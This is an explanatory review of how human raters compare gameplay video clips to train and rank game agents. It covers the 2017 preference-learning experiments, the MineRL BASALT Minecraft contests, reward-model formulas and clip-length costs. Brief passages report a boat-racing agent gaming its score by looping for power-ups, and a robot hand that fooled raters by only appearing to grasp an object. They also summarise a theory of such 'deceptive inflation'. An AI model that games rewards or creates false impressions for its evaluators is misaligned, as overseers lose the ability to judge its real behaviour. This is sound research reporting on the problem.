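# Cost and reliability of human preference judgements over gameplay video clips

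## What raters are asked to do, and what the answers are used for

A human *rater* watches two recordings of a game-playing program (an *agent*) and picks the one that shows better behaviour. Researchers use these preference judgements to train agents and to rank finished ones.

Human preference judgements are used because the numerical reward needed for standard training is often missing or wrong. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward after each step and gradually learns to act in ways that collect more of it. A game's score can sometimes serve as this reward, but it can also encourage the wrong behaviour. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that learned to loop forever picking up power-ups. Its score kept climbing, but it never finished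 the race, and nobody watching a recording would call that good racing.

Other goals have no score at all. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest built around instructions such as making a waterfall in the building game Minecraft and taking a scenic picture of it. An agent could copy a human demonstration, but only if a person can do the task. Nobody can demonstrate how a simulated robot should walk if its joints are nothing like a human's. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the human trainer to a sports coach, who cannot perform at the athlete's level but still gives useful feedback.

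Raters compare two videos rather than score one because Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, especially on robot-movement tasks. They report this from experience and publish no figure for how consistent people were under either format. They did measure the effect on learning, using a program in place of the human rater. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from exact reward totals. On Atari games, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither format was consistently better.

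The case against marks is stronger for long, half-finished tasks. In *BEDD*, which released the judgements from the 2022 Minecraft contest as a dataset, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) ask how anyone would score an agent that only partly completes a task, and how to keep that mark consistent with the marks for other agents. A comparison avoids both problems, but each answer requires two videos, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it could take more time or mental effort. A comparison also does not show absolute quality, so the better of two videos may still show a hopeless agent.

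### Clips, full-episode videos and the possible answers

A *trajectory* is the full sequence of what an agent observed and did in one run of a game. A *clip* is a short stretch of a trajectory, shown as video. Papers also call it a segment, and Christiano and colleagues define it as a sequence of *k* observation–action pairs, (o₀, a₀), (o₁, a₁), …, (oₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁). The rater sees only the rendered images. A *full-episode video* records an attempt at a task from the start until the agent finishes or runs out of time.

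A *pairwise comparison* is a judgement of which of two videos shows better behaviour. Besides "left" and "right", the rater can usually answer *draw*, meaning that the two are equally good. Some forms add *"can't tell"*, meaning that the rater could not judge. These two answers are easy to confuse, but the 2017 system counted a draw in the training data as half a vote for each clip and discarded a "can't tell". The 2022 Minecraft form offered only left, right and draw on the main question, so a rater who could not judge had to pick one of those. A *decisive comparison* is a valid one in which the rater chose left or right.

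### How a comparison becomes a reward

An agent in training needs a reward at every timestep, many millions of times over, and no one can watch that much play. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which clip people would prefer, and let its output serve as the agent's reward. The link between the two is the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in score between two items into the probability that a judge prefers one of them. Applied to clips, the score is the predicted reward r̂ summed over the clip's timesteps:

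$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)\right)}$$

In a simplified example, two clips last four timesteps each, far fewer than real clips. The reward model gives the first clip 0.5, 0.0, 0.6 and 0.1, which sum to 1.2, and the second 0.1, 0.1, 0.0 and 0.0, which sum to 0.2. The exponentials of these sums are about 3.32 and 1.22, so the predicted chance that a rater picks the first clip is 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.22), or 73%. Sums of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the sums. This is why the 2017 system rescaled the predicted rewards before the agent used them.

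Training then adjusts the reward model to make the raters' answers more probable. The penalty for an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks the first clip and 1.31 if the rater picks the second. For a draw, it is the average of the two, 0.81. This average is lowest (0.69) when the sums are equal, so training on a draw moves them closer together.

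As Christiano and colleagues note, the sum treats the rater as indifferent to when in the clip something happens. Because the sum covers the whole clip, a single answer also doesn't identify which moment decided it. If the left clip wins because a shot lands in its last half-second, the label credits the whole clip, and only many other comparisons, with and without such shots, can show that the shot mattered.

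Raters also make mistakes, which the plain formula penalises too heavily. If the sums differ by 10 and the rater hits the wrong key, the formula gives that answer a probability of about 0.00005 and a penalty of 10, which is enough for one slip to distort the reward model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Every answer then has a probability of at least 5%, and the penalty for the same slip falls to about 3. The 73% in the first example becomes 71%. They did not measure the 10%, so it should not be used as an estimate of how often raters err.

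The same formula can be used in reverse to produce *synthetic labels*, comparisons that a program answers in place of a person. Shah and colleagues suggested this to contestants in 2021 for quick tests in Minecraft tasks that have a score. Their version multiplies each trajectory's total reward by a constant β, which sets how reliable the simulated rater is. At β = 0, the rater chooses at random. When the totals differ by 1, it chooses the better trajectory 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. The synthetic rater in the 2017 experiments always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

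### Training labels: the 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues worked with eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each has a known reward, which the experimenters hid from the agent and used to measure how well it had learned. While the agent played, raters compared pairs of clips from its trajectories, and a reward model learned from their answers and gave the agent updated rewards.

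The clips lasted 1.5 seconds for the robot tasks and about 1.7 seconds (25 timesteps) for the Atari games. The human-feedback runs used 700 comparisons per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game. Raters answered with the arrow keys, pressing left or right to choose a clip, up for a tie, and down for "can't tell".

Most of the raters were contractors who knew neither the environments nor the algorithm. For Atari, they were first asked to play the game for five minutes, because a short clip often does not show what a game is about. They then had to select the clip "in which better things happen", counting only events they saw in the clips. They were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, how many lives it had left and what level it was on. This rule was necessary because the two clips generally began from different situations, so one agent might start in far more trouble than the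 other.

The instructions also spelled out what "better" meant. In BeamRider, shooting enemy ships was good and getting shot was very bad. For the four-legged Ant robot, raters were told to look first at whether it was standing upright, and to break ties by its speed to the right. Because the instructions were this specific, the experiment mainly tests whether raters can pass on a goal that somebody else has defined, much more than it tests their taste. For behaviours with no existing reward, such as a one-legged robot doing backflips, the authors gave the feedback themselves. One of them also supplied the labels for two of the eight robot tasks.

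The system trained three reward predictors, drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as it needed, and showed raters the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. Rater agreement measured on these pairs may therefore not apply to pairs picked at random.

### Evaluation judgements: MineRL BASALT

The second use comes after training. MineRL BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) was a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022. Teams submitted agents for four Minecraft tasks that had an English description but no reward function. Raters compared videos of whole attempts, and their answers decided the winners. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) gives the time limits for 2022. The last column shows one of the extra questions raters answered that year.

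| Task | What the agent must do | Time limit | Example of a question for raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Find a natural cave without digging down to one | 3 minutes | Did this player find a cave? |
| MakeWaterfall | Build a waterfall, then end the attempt while facing it, which counts as taking its picture | 5 minutes | Which player took the better picture? |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Build a pen beside a village house and get two animals of one kind into it | 5 minutes | Does the pen hold at least two animals of the same type? |
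| BuildVillageHouse | Build a house in the village's style without harming the village, then show it off | 12 minutes | Which house better matches the style of the village? |

At Minecraft's 20 steps a second, the longest attempt runs to 14,400 steps, against the 25 timesteps of an Atari clip.

In 2021 the organisers compared agents in "matches". In each match, a hired contractor watched videos of two agents attempting the same task with the same *seed*, the number from which Minecraft generates a world, and decided which agent had done the task better. Both agents had the same starting point and surroundings, so the contractor, unlike the raters of 2017, did not have to allow for a head start. The organisers used the same procedure in a separate round, asking which agent behaved more like a human, to award a side prize.

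In 2022 the organisers moved the work to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs, and asked raters for much more about each pair of recordings. Each page showed the task description, example videos of good attempts and the two recordings. The rater first answered direct questions about what each player had achieved, then several comparative ones (left, right, draw or not applicable), then the main question of which player was better overall. Finally, the rater wrote a justification of at least 100 characters, which the organisers read to weed out careless work. Milani and colleagues report in the dataset paper that 3,049 such judgements yielded 27,905 separate comparison points.

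The 2022 evaluation had few judgements for the number of agents it ranked. Its 3,049 judgements had to place 17 agents on four tasks, so each agent appeared roughly 80 to 110 times per task. In 2017, training one agent on a single Atari game used 5,500 labels. A wrong judgement also matters more in evaluation, because it directly affects the ranking, while a wrong training label is diluted among thousands of others. The Atari experimenters could also check the finished agent against the true score. In 2022, the top three places in the ranking carried prizes of $7,000, $4,000 and $3,000.

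There is no independent standard to check the raters' judgements against. Shah and colleagues accepted this in the 2021 proposal, saying that contestants should aim for what raters would reward, regardless of what the organisers cared about. They added that in a real application someone would have to make sure that the judgements track real-world value. A reader who wants to use a BASALT-style ranking as evidence of competence has to do the same.

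### From judgements to a ranking

The organisers turned the answers into scores with *TrueSkill*, a rating system that Herbrich, Minka and Graepel published in 2006. It keeps an estimate of each agent's skill and a standard deviation that measures the uncertainty of that estimate. After a win, the winner's estimate rises and the loser's falls. A draw pulls the two estimates towards each other. Estimates change more when the result is surprising or the agent's skill is still uncertain. Uncertainty tends to shrink with each result, so a newcomer's estimate moves faster than an established agent's. The Elo system from chess also moves points from loser to winner but, as the dataset paper notes, attaches no uncertainty to the rating. In 2022 the software chose each pair of videos to reduce the uncertainty in the TrueSkill estimates as much as possible.

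An agent can be good at finding caves and bad at building houses, so the organisers computed a separate TrueSkill score for each of the four tasks. Before combining the scores, they subtracted the task's average across all submissions from each score and divided by the standard deviation, or by 1 if the standard deviation was smaller. This minimum keeps small differences from being magnified on a task where every agent fails in the same way. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.2, an agent 0.3 above average gets 0.3 points instead of 1.5.

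The scores measure an agent only relative to the others in the pool, so scores from 2021 and 2022 cannot be compared directly. In 2022 the organisers added reference points to the scale by including recordings of two expert humans and of an agent that pressed keys at random. The 2021 scores were also uncertain. The standard deviation for one agent on one task was typically about 0.7, and Shah and colleagues wrote in their retrospective that a second round of judging might plausibly have reordered the top three teams.

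## What raters can and cannot see in a gameplay clip

Preference judgements, whether used for training or ranking, depend on what a rater can learn from the video. A rater can see a ship explode or a paddle miss the ball. But some things that matter never appear on screen or happened before the clip began, and the rater can only guess at others, such as whether the player knew what it was doing.

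| What the rater would need to know | Example | Does the video show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Events during the clip | The agent shoots an enemy ship | Yes |
| Forces and other internal quantities | The torque at a robot's joints | No |
| Things outside or behind the picture | A pendulum that has left the side of the screen | No, and the rater may not notice |
| The past | Lives already lost | Only if the game displays it |
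| The future | A car about to hit a wall | Only as a prediction |
| Skill and intent | Whether the player noticed a cave | Only by inference |

### Hidden quantities and misleading camera angles

The standard versions of the 2017 robot tasks subtract a penalty when the robot applies large torques, the turning forces at its joints. Two robots can move in much the same way on video while one applies far larger torques than the other. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because raters cannot see torques directly and a reward that includes them is a poor model of what people prefer. This made the experiment fairer, since the true reward used for comparison no longer included something no rater could judge. However, the results don't show whether people can teach a robot to move gently. Anyone who cares about energy use or wear has to measure it and add it to the learned reward separately.

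The Atari games displayed the score on screen, and a reward model could have learned to read it instead of learning what good play looks like. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score area in all seven games, and also hid the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. Anyone collecting judgements must also decide whether to hide the score in the raters' videos. If raters can see it, they can compare two numbers instead of judging the play, and their answers then add little information beyond the score.

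A rater can also notice things that the reward model cannot use. In the Atari experiments, the predicted reward at each timestep depended on the last four frames the agent received, about a quarter of a second of play. A rater might prefer a clip because the agent lured an enemy to one side and slipped past it a second later. No four-frame window contains the whole manoeuvre, so the reward model can only assign reward based on how separate parts of it look.

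Sometimes the agent moves completely out of view. In one robot task, the agent moves a cart to keep a pendulum upright, and the pendulum could leave the picture. The instructions told raters to expect many "can't tell" answers because of this. If one pendulum was out of sight and the other was visible and had not fallen, raters were to prefer the visible one, which gives the agent some reason to stay in view. The instructions did not say how to compare a fallen pendulum with one out of sight. Since the system discarded "can't tell" answers, the reward model probably learned little about what happened off screen, and a wider camera view would be a simpler fix than special instructions.

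Raters can report when they know something is out of sight, so a clip that looks complete but misleads them is a worse problem. OpenAI described such a case in a 2017 blog post on the same research. Raters were teaching a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, and the hand learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the object. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

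Presumably some of the hand's early movements happened to look like grasps, raters preferred them, and training made them more common, so the illusion could arise without any plan to deceive. More raters would probably not have helped, because everyone watching from that angle saw the same illusion. High agreement between raters therefore doesn't guarantee that they are right.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general theory of such failures. It assumes that raters infer what happened from what they see, then compare clips by the reward they believe each one earned. An agent trained on these comparisons maximises this believed reward, which equals true reward plus whatever raters overestimate, minus whatever they underestimate. If the agent earns less true reward than the best possible agent, its believed reward is still at least as high, so raters must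 overestimate its reward more, or underestimate it less, than they do the best agent's.

Lang and colleagues call the first failure *deceptive inflation*, and the grasping hand is an example. In the second, *overjustification*, the agent gives up real reward to correct a bad impression. An example would be a hand that finished late because it kept stopping to show the object to the camera.

### The instructions given to contractors in 2017

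Christiano and colleagues printed their contractors' instructions in an appendix. Most of the rules compensate for something that a clip of under two seconds leaves out or makes unclear.

The robot instructions specified where raters should look, but included no practice session like the five minutes of play for Atari. In several tasks the robot has to move right, and it is not obvious which part of a flailing stick figure to follow, so the instructions defined a "center" for each of these robots. For the one-legged Hopper it was the joint closest to the pointed end, for Walker the joint where three limbs meet, and for Swimmer a mark in the middle of the body. Raters compared how the center moved and, for Hopper and Walker, broke ties by its height.

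If raters were not told to ignore how the agent reached its situation, a rater comparing a clip from the fifth level of a game with one from the first might give the fifth-level agent credit for getting so far, even though it did nothing in the clip to earn it. The reward model could then learn to reward the scenery of the fifth level. Telling raters to judge only what they see happen in the clip also discourages them from giving credit for what they expect to happen next.

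The instructions told contractors to treat a clip that began after the agent's death as "purely average play". Marking it down would train the reward model to penalise the frames after the death instead of the move that caused it. But if the clip showed the agent dying, or might contain even one frame of the death, contractors had to count it as definitely bad. This catches more deaths but sometimes penalises a harmless clip.

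The instructions for two robot tasks included a rule for averaging over time. In Reacher, the goal is to keep a green dot on a robot arm as close as possible to a red one. Under the rule, being near for a while and far for a while is worse than staying at an intermediate distance throughout. Few raters would order clips this way unprompted; one might go by the closest approach and another by the final position. A penalty equal to the square of the distance gives the same ordering. Half a clip at distance 0 and half at distance 2 has an average penalty of 2, while a whole clip at distance 1 has an average penalty of 1.

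The Atari contractors were also instructed to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused. This means the system discards fewer labels, but it probably also leads some contractors to guess when they are unsure.

Christiano and colleagues did not compare results with and without any of these rules, so it is unclear how much each one helped. One result suggests that strict scoring of events is not always best. In the racing game Enduro, the agent earns reward by passing other cars, which an agent moving at random rarely does. The human raters tended to reward any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their answers did better than one trained on the true score by the comparable standard method.

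### The Qbert failure

In Qbert, a character hops around a pyramid of blocks and changes their colour by landing on them. Contractors were told that changing as many blocks as possible was good, and that jumping off the side or running into enemies was very bad. The agent trained on their answers never learned to beat the first level. An agent trained on synthetic labels learned slowly but eventually did about as well as one trained directly on the score.

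Christiano and colleagues suggest that short Qbert clips may be confusing and difficult to evaluate. A program produced the synthetic labels by adding up the points in clips of the same length, so the clips did contain enough scoring events to learn from. If the clips were the problem, it was because people couldn't interpret them. In 1.7 seconds, a rater has to notice which blocks changed colour and whether the last hop ended safely, in two videos at once.

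The Qbert result has other possible explanations. Human labels often did somewhat worse than synthetic ones across the Atari games, and the paper lists three possible causes, any of which could also have affected Qbert: labelling errors, contractors who judged inconsistently within one run, and uneven labelling rates that concentrated the labels on narrow parts of the game. The human-label result also comes from a single run, whereas the synthetic-label result is an average of three. The paper reports no repeat with longer clips, which would have given raters more context.

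If a game has a score, researchers planning a new study can cheaply test in advance whether raters can judge its clips. They can show a few raters pairs of clips whose true scores clearly differ and count how often the raters pick the higher-scoring one. If the raters do little better than chance, the clips are too hard to judge or the instructions are unclear, and collecting thousands more answers won't help.

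### Do people judge the reward or the decisions?

Even when a clip is easy to read, it is unclear what a rater's preference measures. The Bradley–Terry formula for clips assumes that people tend to prefer the clip in which the agent collects more total reward, called the *partial return*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that this assumption is flawed because people also care about where the agent starts and ends up.

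They propose that people judge *regret*, the amount of reward an agent gives up by playing less well than it could. In a game without chance events, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left(\sum_t r_t + V^*(\text{end})\right)$$

where V\* is the reward that a perfect player could still collect from a given position. A clip of perfect play has a regret of zero, however bad the position was to begin with.

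One of their examples has two cars near a brick wall. The first car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before it hits. The second starts out about to crash, but swerves and escapes with a scrape. For illustration, we can assign a penalty of 5 points to the crash and 1 point to the scrape.

- **Partial return:** The first car scores 0 within its clip and the second scores −1, so the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers the first.
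- **Regret:** The first car goes from a position worth 0 to one worth −5, a regret of 5. The second starts at −1, because even a perfect driver would have scraped the wall, and loses exactly that, so its regret is 0. With regret in place of reward, the formula gives a 99% chance that a rater prefers the second.

Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers will prefer the second car. A rater following the 2017 instructions would choose the first, because the scrape is the only bad event in either clip.

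Chance complicates this further, because a bad decision can turn out well. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with even odds of winning a prize or losing 10. If the prize is 11, the gamble gains 0.5 on average and is worth taking. If the prize is 9, the gamble loses 0.5 on average. In both cases, a rater who always prefers the clip with the higher reward ranks the winning gamble first, the safe choice second and the losing gamble last, so these rankings can't show whether the agent should gamble, however many are collected. A rater who judges the decision ranks both gambling clips above the safe one when the prize is 11 and below it when the prize is 9.

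#### What the human studies found

Knox and colleagues recruited subjects on Amazon Mechanical Turk to test which account fits real people. The task was a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. A van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move subtracted 1 or 2 points, depending on the road surface. Coins added 1 point and roadblocks subtracted 1.

The subjects learned these values as dollar amounts and practised driving the van. Each then compared 40–50 pairs of short paths. The researchers removed subjects who scored poorly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

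Regret predicted these answers better than partial return did. The average penalty, computed as in the reward model's training, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. The regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the answer a subject chose, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. The difference is real, but neither model predicts individual answers well.

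A second test compared pairs of paths with the same difference in partial return. Subjects still tended to prefer the path that improved the van's position more. The rank correlations were at least 0.3, which is hard to explain if people only add up rewards.

With training sets of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model, while with about 180 or more, both always did. But the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs solely to improve the partial-return model's performance, and without that batch it did worse than driving at random.

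These results may not fully apply to Atari clips. The subjects could see the whole map, knew what everything was worth and had time to work out a better route. Judging regret requires a rater to recognise good play, which is harder for someone with five minutes' experience of a game. Still, the Enduro result fits the regret account, because getting close to another car improves the agent's position before it earns any points.

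If people judge clips by regret but the system treats their answers as partial return, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that the system would learn an advantage function and use it as a reward function. An action's *advantage* is zero if it is the best one available, and otherwise negative by the amount it falls short of the best. *Regret* is the sum of the advantages of the agent's actions, with its sign reversed. The system would therefore learn how far each action falls short of the best one, instead of the points at stake in the game. This can still train an agent, because it discourages mistakes as soon as they happen. But someone who inspects the learned values to find out what people care about would misread them.

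The partial-return model predicts preferences only from the difference between the two clips' summed rewards, so comparisons of equally long clips can't show whether an extra second of play is good or bad. In a task that ends at a goal, adding the same constant to every timestep's reward can reverse the best behaviour without changing any predicted preference between such clips. Knox and colleagues give the example of a penalty of 1 per step, which makes an agent hurry to the goal. If the added constant turns that penalty into a bonus of 1 per step, the agent avoids the goal forever.

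The 2017 experiments avoided this problem because they had no variable-length episodes. Christiano and colleagues had removed them because the moment an episode ends can reveal what the task is.

#### Changing what raters judge

Raters' criteria can change. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues used the delivery game to test whether they could push people towards one standard or the other (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, 2025).

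In the first experiment, 39 subjects saw each path's partial return, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Nobody was told to use the numbers, but the judgements of both groups that saw them moved significantly towards the measure they were shown. This shows only that people can be influenced, because in a real project nobody has the true reward needed to calculate these numbers.

The second experiment trained ten subjects to calculate partial return and use it in their choices, trained ten to do the same with regret, and gave ten no such training. Each subject compared 50 pairs. Both kinds of training worked when the subjects judged the same game. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a new game about a spaceship, only training in partial return still had an effect. The subjects trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the method, so Hatgis-Kessell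 and colleagues suspect that the effort wore them out.

The third experiment changed only the wording of the question. This moved people towards the intended standard in some settings, but the effect was not significant in all of them.

The 2017 rule to judge only witnessed events cleared up confusion, and it probably also pushed raters towards partial return, which was the standard built into the reward model and the easier of the two to apply. Without such a rule, raters are likely to mix the standards. A collector should decide which standard the training method uses and state it in the instructions. The collector should also keep the wording of the question fixed, because answers to "which path do you prefer?" and "which shows better behavior?" may not measure the same thing.

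### Judging skill and human-likeness

Full-episode videos show how an attempt ends, so raters have to guess much less about what happens next. But raters may also be asked harder questions about them. In the 2022 Minecraft contest, Milani and colleagues asked about visible facts, such as whether the player had created a waterfall, and about the player's perception. Raters had to say which player was better at noticing potential caves in its field of vision, and which was better at realising that it had found one. The videos are in the first person, so a rater can see that a cave was in view. If the player walks past it, the rater can't tell from the video whether the player missed the cave or ignored it.

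Raters' written explanations suggest that they infer human motives to explain what they cannot see in the clip. One wrote that the left player "went AFK" (away from keyboard). Another preferred a player that had not finished the task, because it at least seemed to know how to navigate.

Separate questions still help to locate an agent's weaknesses. The agent from GoUp, one of the top two teams, came closer than other agents to the human players' rate of creating waterfalls, but it chose poor locations and took poor pictures. In the cave task, it searched sensibly and reached promising areas but struggled to find caves. Milani and colleagues infer that its cave detector may have been the weak point, based partly on how the agent was built, which no rater could see.

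They recommend using the agent that pressed keys at random to check whether the raters' answers make sense. It should do badly on every question except the one about avoiding harm to the village. An agent that achieves nothing can easily do well on that question, so a good score on it is not evidence of skill.

#### The KAIROS rater study

Human-likeness is the most open-ended of these judgements. KAIROS, the team that won the 2021 Minecraft contest and its prize for the most human-like agent, ran a rater study of its own. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*, compared four kinds of player:

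- **Behaviour cloning:** an agent that learned only by imitating recordings of people.
- **Engineered:** an agent that followed hand-written routines, moved around at random, and used a trained image classifier to recognise its surroundings.
- **Hybrid:** the team's main agent, which was almost the same but had learned to navigate from human recordings.
- **Human:** recordings of people, who did not always complete the task.

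Seven raters made 268 comparisons between pairs of videos drawn from a set of 160. For each pair, they said which player did the task better, which was faster and which behaved more like a human. They could answer "None", which counted as a draw. The picture was very coarse because the agents received images of only 64 × 64 pixels, and the researchers enlarged all the videos to 512 × 512 without adding detail.

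The table gives the TrueSkill scores for two of the three questions. Their standard deviations range from about 1.2 to 2.5 points.

| Task | Question | Behaviour cloning | Engineered | Hybrid | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Best | 24.3 | 24.3 | 25.1 | 32.9 |
| FindCave | More human-like | 21.5 | 26.6 | 28.3 | 39.0 |
| MakeWaterfall | Best | 15.2 | 23.2 | 26.5 | 24.4 |
| MakeWaterfall | More human-like | 21.3 | 24.5 | 26.9 | 26.5 |
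| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Best | 21.9 | 23.6 | 26.5 | 33.9 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | More human-like | 21.5 | 25.5 | 28.0 | 40.6 |
| BuildVillageHouse | Best | 19.8 | 25.8 | 23.8 | 39.1 |
| BuildVillageHouse | More human-like | 16.0 | 27.4 | 24.6 | 39.6 |

In three of the four tasks, raters could clearly tell people from agents despite the poor picture. In FindCave, the human recordings score 10.7 points higher than the hybrid agent on human-likeness. With that gap, under TrueSkill's standard settings and ignoring draws, raters would pick the person about 95% of the time. In MakeWaterfall, the hybrid agent scores 0.4 points higher, so raters would pick each about equally often.

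The scores for human-likeness closely follow the scores for doing the task best. The four players rank in the same order on both questions in every task except FindCave, where two agents that are practically tied for best swap places. The agent that learned purely by imitating people came last for human-likeness in all four tasks. Goecks and colleagues attribute this to its lack of a routine for escaping from water and other obstacles.

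Raters seem to have taken incompetent play as a sign of a machine. One answer may also have influenced the next, since raters answered all three questions about the same pair. Either way, the human-likeness question added little information beyond the question about who did best.

On speed, however, the hybrid agent outscored the human players in MakeWaterfall, 28.9 to 18.9, because people spent longer looking for a good spot and took longer to end the attempt. A viewer can see the delay but has to guess the reason, and a careful search can look much like wandering.

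The 268 comparisons were spread over four tasks, so each kind of player appeared only about 33 times per task. The team was also evaluating its own agent. The large gaps are convincing, but small ones such as the hybrid agent's lead over people in MakeWaterfall are not.

#### What "human-like" means

In 2022 the contest organisers asked raters which player "seemed more human-like (rather than a bot or computer player)". No agent beat the two human experts on this or any other question. Those experts set a higher standard than the mixed recordings in the KAIROS study, so the two results don't conflict.

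Milani and colleagues are themselves unsure whether "human-like" should mean behaving like someone at a keyboard or like a person inside the game world, and whether the comparison should be with a novice or an expert. A beginner who falls into a lake and flounders is behaving in a very human way, but the KAIROS results suggest that raters might well judge that player to be a bot.

Milani and colleagues suggest replacing some of the questions raters answer with more detailed ones about human-likeness, and combining these with the Navigation Turing Test, which Devlin and colleagues published in 2021. In that test, people compare videos of characters moving through a game and judge which moves more like a human. The test covers only navigation, so success at a larger task is less likely to influence their judgement. Milani and colleagues note that tasks such as building a house are much more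 complex, and that raters would have to separate how a player behaves from how well it does.

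## Choosing clip length and playback speed

A longer clip gives the rater more context, but it takes longer to judge, and the judgement is less informative about any single moment in it. Faster playback saves time but makes details easier to miss.

### What the 2017 experiments found about length

Christiano and colleagues chose their clip lengths based on how long raters took to answer. Raters needed a while to understand the situation in very short clips, so trimming those clips further saved little time. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly linearly with length. The researchers tried to pick the shortest length at which this linear growth held, so they used clips of 1.5 seconds for the robots and about 1.7 seconds for Atari.

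The robot clips all lasted 1.5 seconds, which covered 15 to 60 timesteps depending on the task. Fixing the length in seconds rather than timesteps makes sense if the limit is how fast a person can take in a scene, because that doesn't depend on how often the robot's controller acts.

They also found that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. For example, one comparison of four-second clips would improve the reward model more than one comparison of two-second clips, but less than two such comparisons.

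The paper reports these findings in a few sentences, without a timing curve or the number of raters. No later study of game agents seems to have shown human raters the same play in clips of several lengths. The findings deserve some weight because the team collected about 44,000 human comparisons in its main experiments, but they are closer to practical observations than to measured results.

Christiano and colleagues tested an extreme case by replacing the clips with single frames on the robot tasks. In this *ablation* (an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much it mattered), they trained each agent on 700 synthetic labels and averaged five runs per task. They saw large differences in performance and concluded that single frames would have needed significantly more comparisons to reach the same results. They did not run this test on Atari, where the reward model needed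 several consecutive frames as input.

Because a program supplied the answers, the ablation measures how much the reward model can learn from a label on one frame, not how well people judge stills. People would probably do worse than the program, because the rewards in these tasks depend partly on velocity. The program could take velocity from the simulator, but a person looking at a still of a robot can't tell whether it is moving left or right. Stills wouldn't save much time either, since Christiano and colleagues found that people compared short clips nearly as fast as single states.

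Longer clips also produce fewer draws when points are rare. Two Atari clips often both score zero, and the synthetic rater then records a draw. Such draws never made up a large majority of the 2017 data, and Christiano and colleagues credit this to comparing clips instead of single states. For example, if scoring events occurred at random, once every five seconds on average, two single frames would both contain no scoring event 97% of the time, compared with 51% for two 1.7-second clips and 14% for two five-second clips. Human raters can sometimes choose between two scoreless clips, so the benefit is probably smaller for them.

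Akrour and colleagues had earlier asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues, who used short clips, say they gathered about 100 times as many comparisons with less than 10 times as much human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long. This shows that people can judge short clips quickly. It doesn't show that an agent learns more from an hour of human time spent on short clips, because the two projects used different tasks and learning methods.

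### A model of judging time

A simple model of judging time has a fixed part and a part that grows with the clip:

$$T = a + bL, \qquad b = \frac{k\,n}{s}$$

*T* is the time per answer and *L* is the clip's length, both in seconds. The fixed part, *a*, is the time spent understanding the scene, deciding and pressing a key. The time added per second of clip, *b*, depends on the number of viewings, *n*, the playback speed, *s*, and *k*, which is 1 if both clips play at once or 2 if they play one after the other.

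Suppose *a* is 2 seconds and both clips play once, at the same time and at normal speed, so *b* is 1. A pair of 1.5-second clips then takes 3.5 seconds to judge. This is within the 3–5 seconds per answer that the 2017 contractors averaged, but other values fit equally well. For example, a rater who has a fixed time of half a second and watches the pair twice also takes 3.5 seconds.

Choosing a length also requires an assumption about how much an answer is worth. In the 2017 study, longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame. A simple formula with this property makes the value of an answer proportional to clip length *L* raised to a power *p* between 0 and 1. The table uses *p* = 0.5, the square root, and all its values are illustrative.

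| Clip length | Time per answer | Answers in 10 minutes | Value per answer | Total value in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 2.5 s | 240 | 0.71 | 170 |
| 1.5 s | 3.5 s | 171 | 1.22 | 210 |
| 2 s | 4 s | 150 | 1.41 | 212 |
| 6 s | 8 s | 75 | 2.45 | 184 |
| 30 s | 32 s | 19 | 5.48 | 103 |

The total is highest at 2 seconds, the length at which the fixed time equals the viewing time. In general, maximising value per second of work gives

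$$L^{*} = \frac{a}{b} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With *p* = 0.5, this length is *a*/*b*. Raters spend most of their time understanding the scene if clips are shorter than this, and watching if they are longer. The 2017 rule of choosing the shortest clip in the linear range probably gives a similar length.

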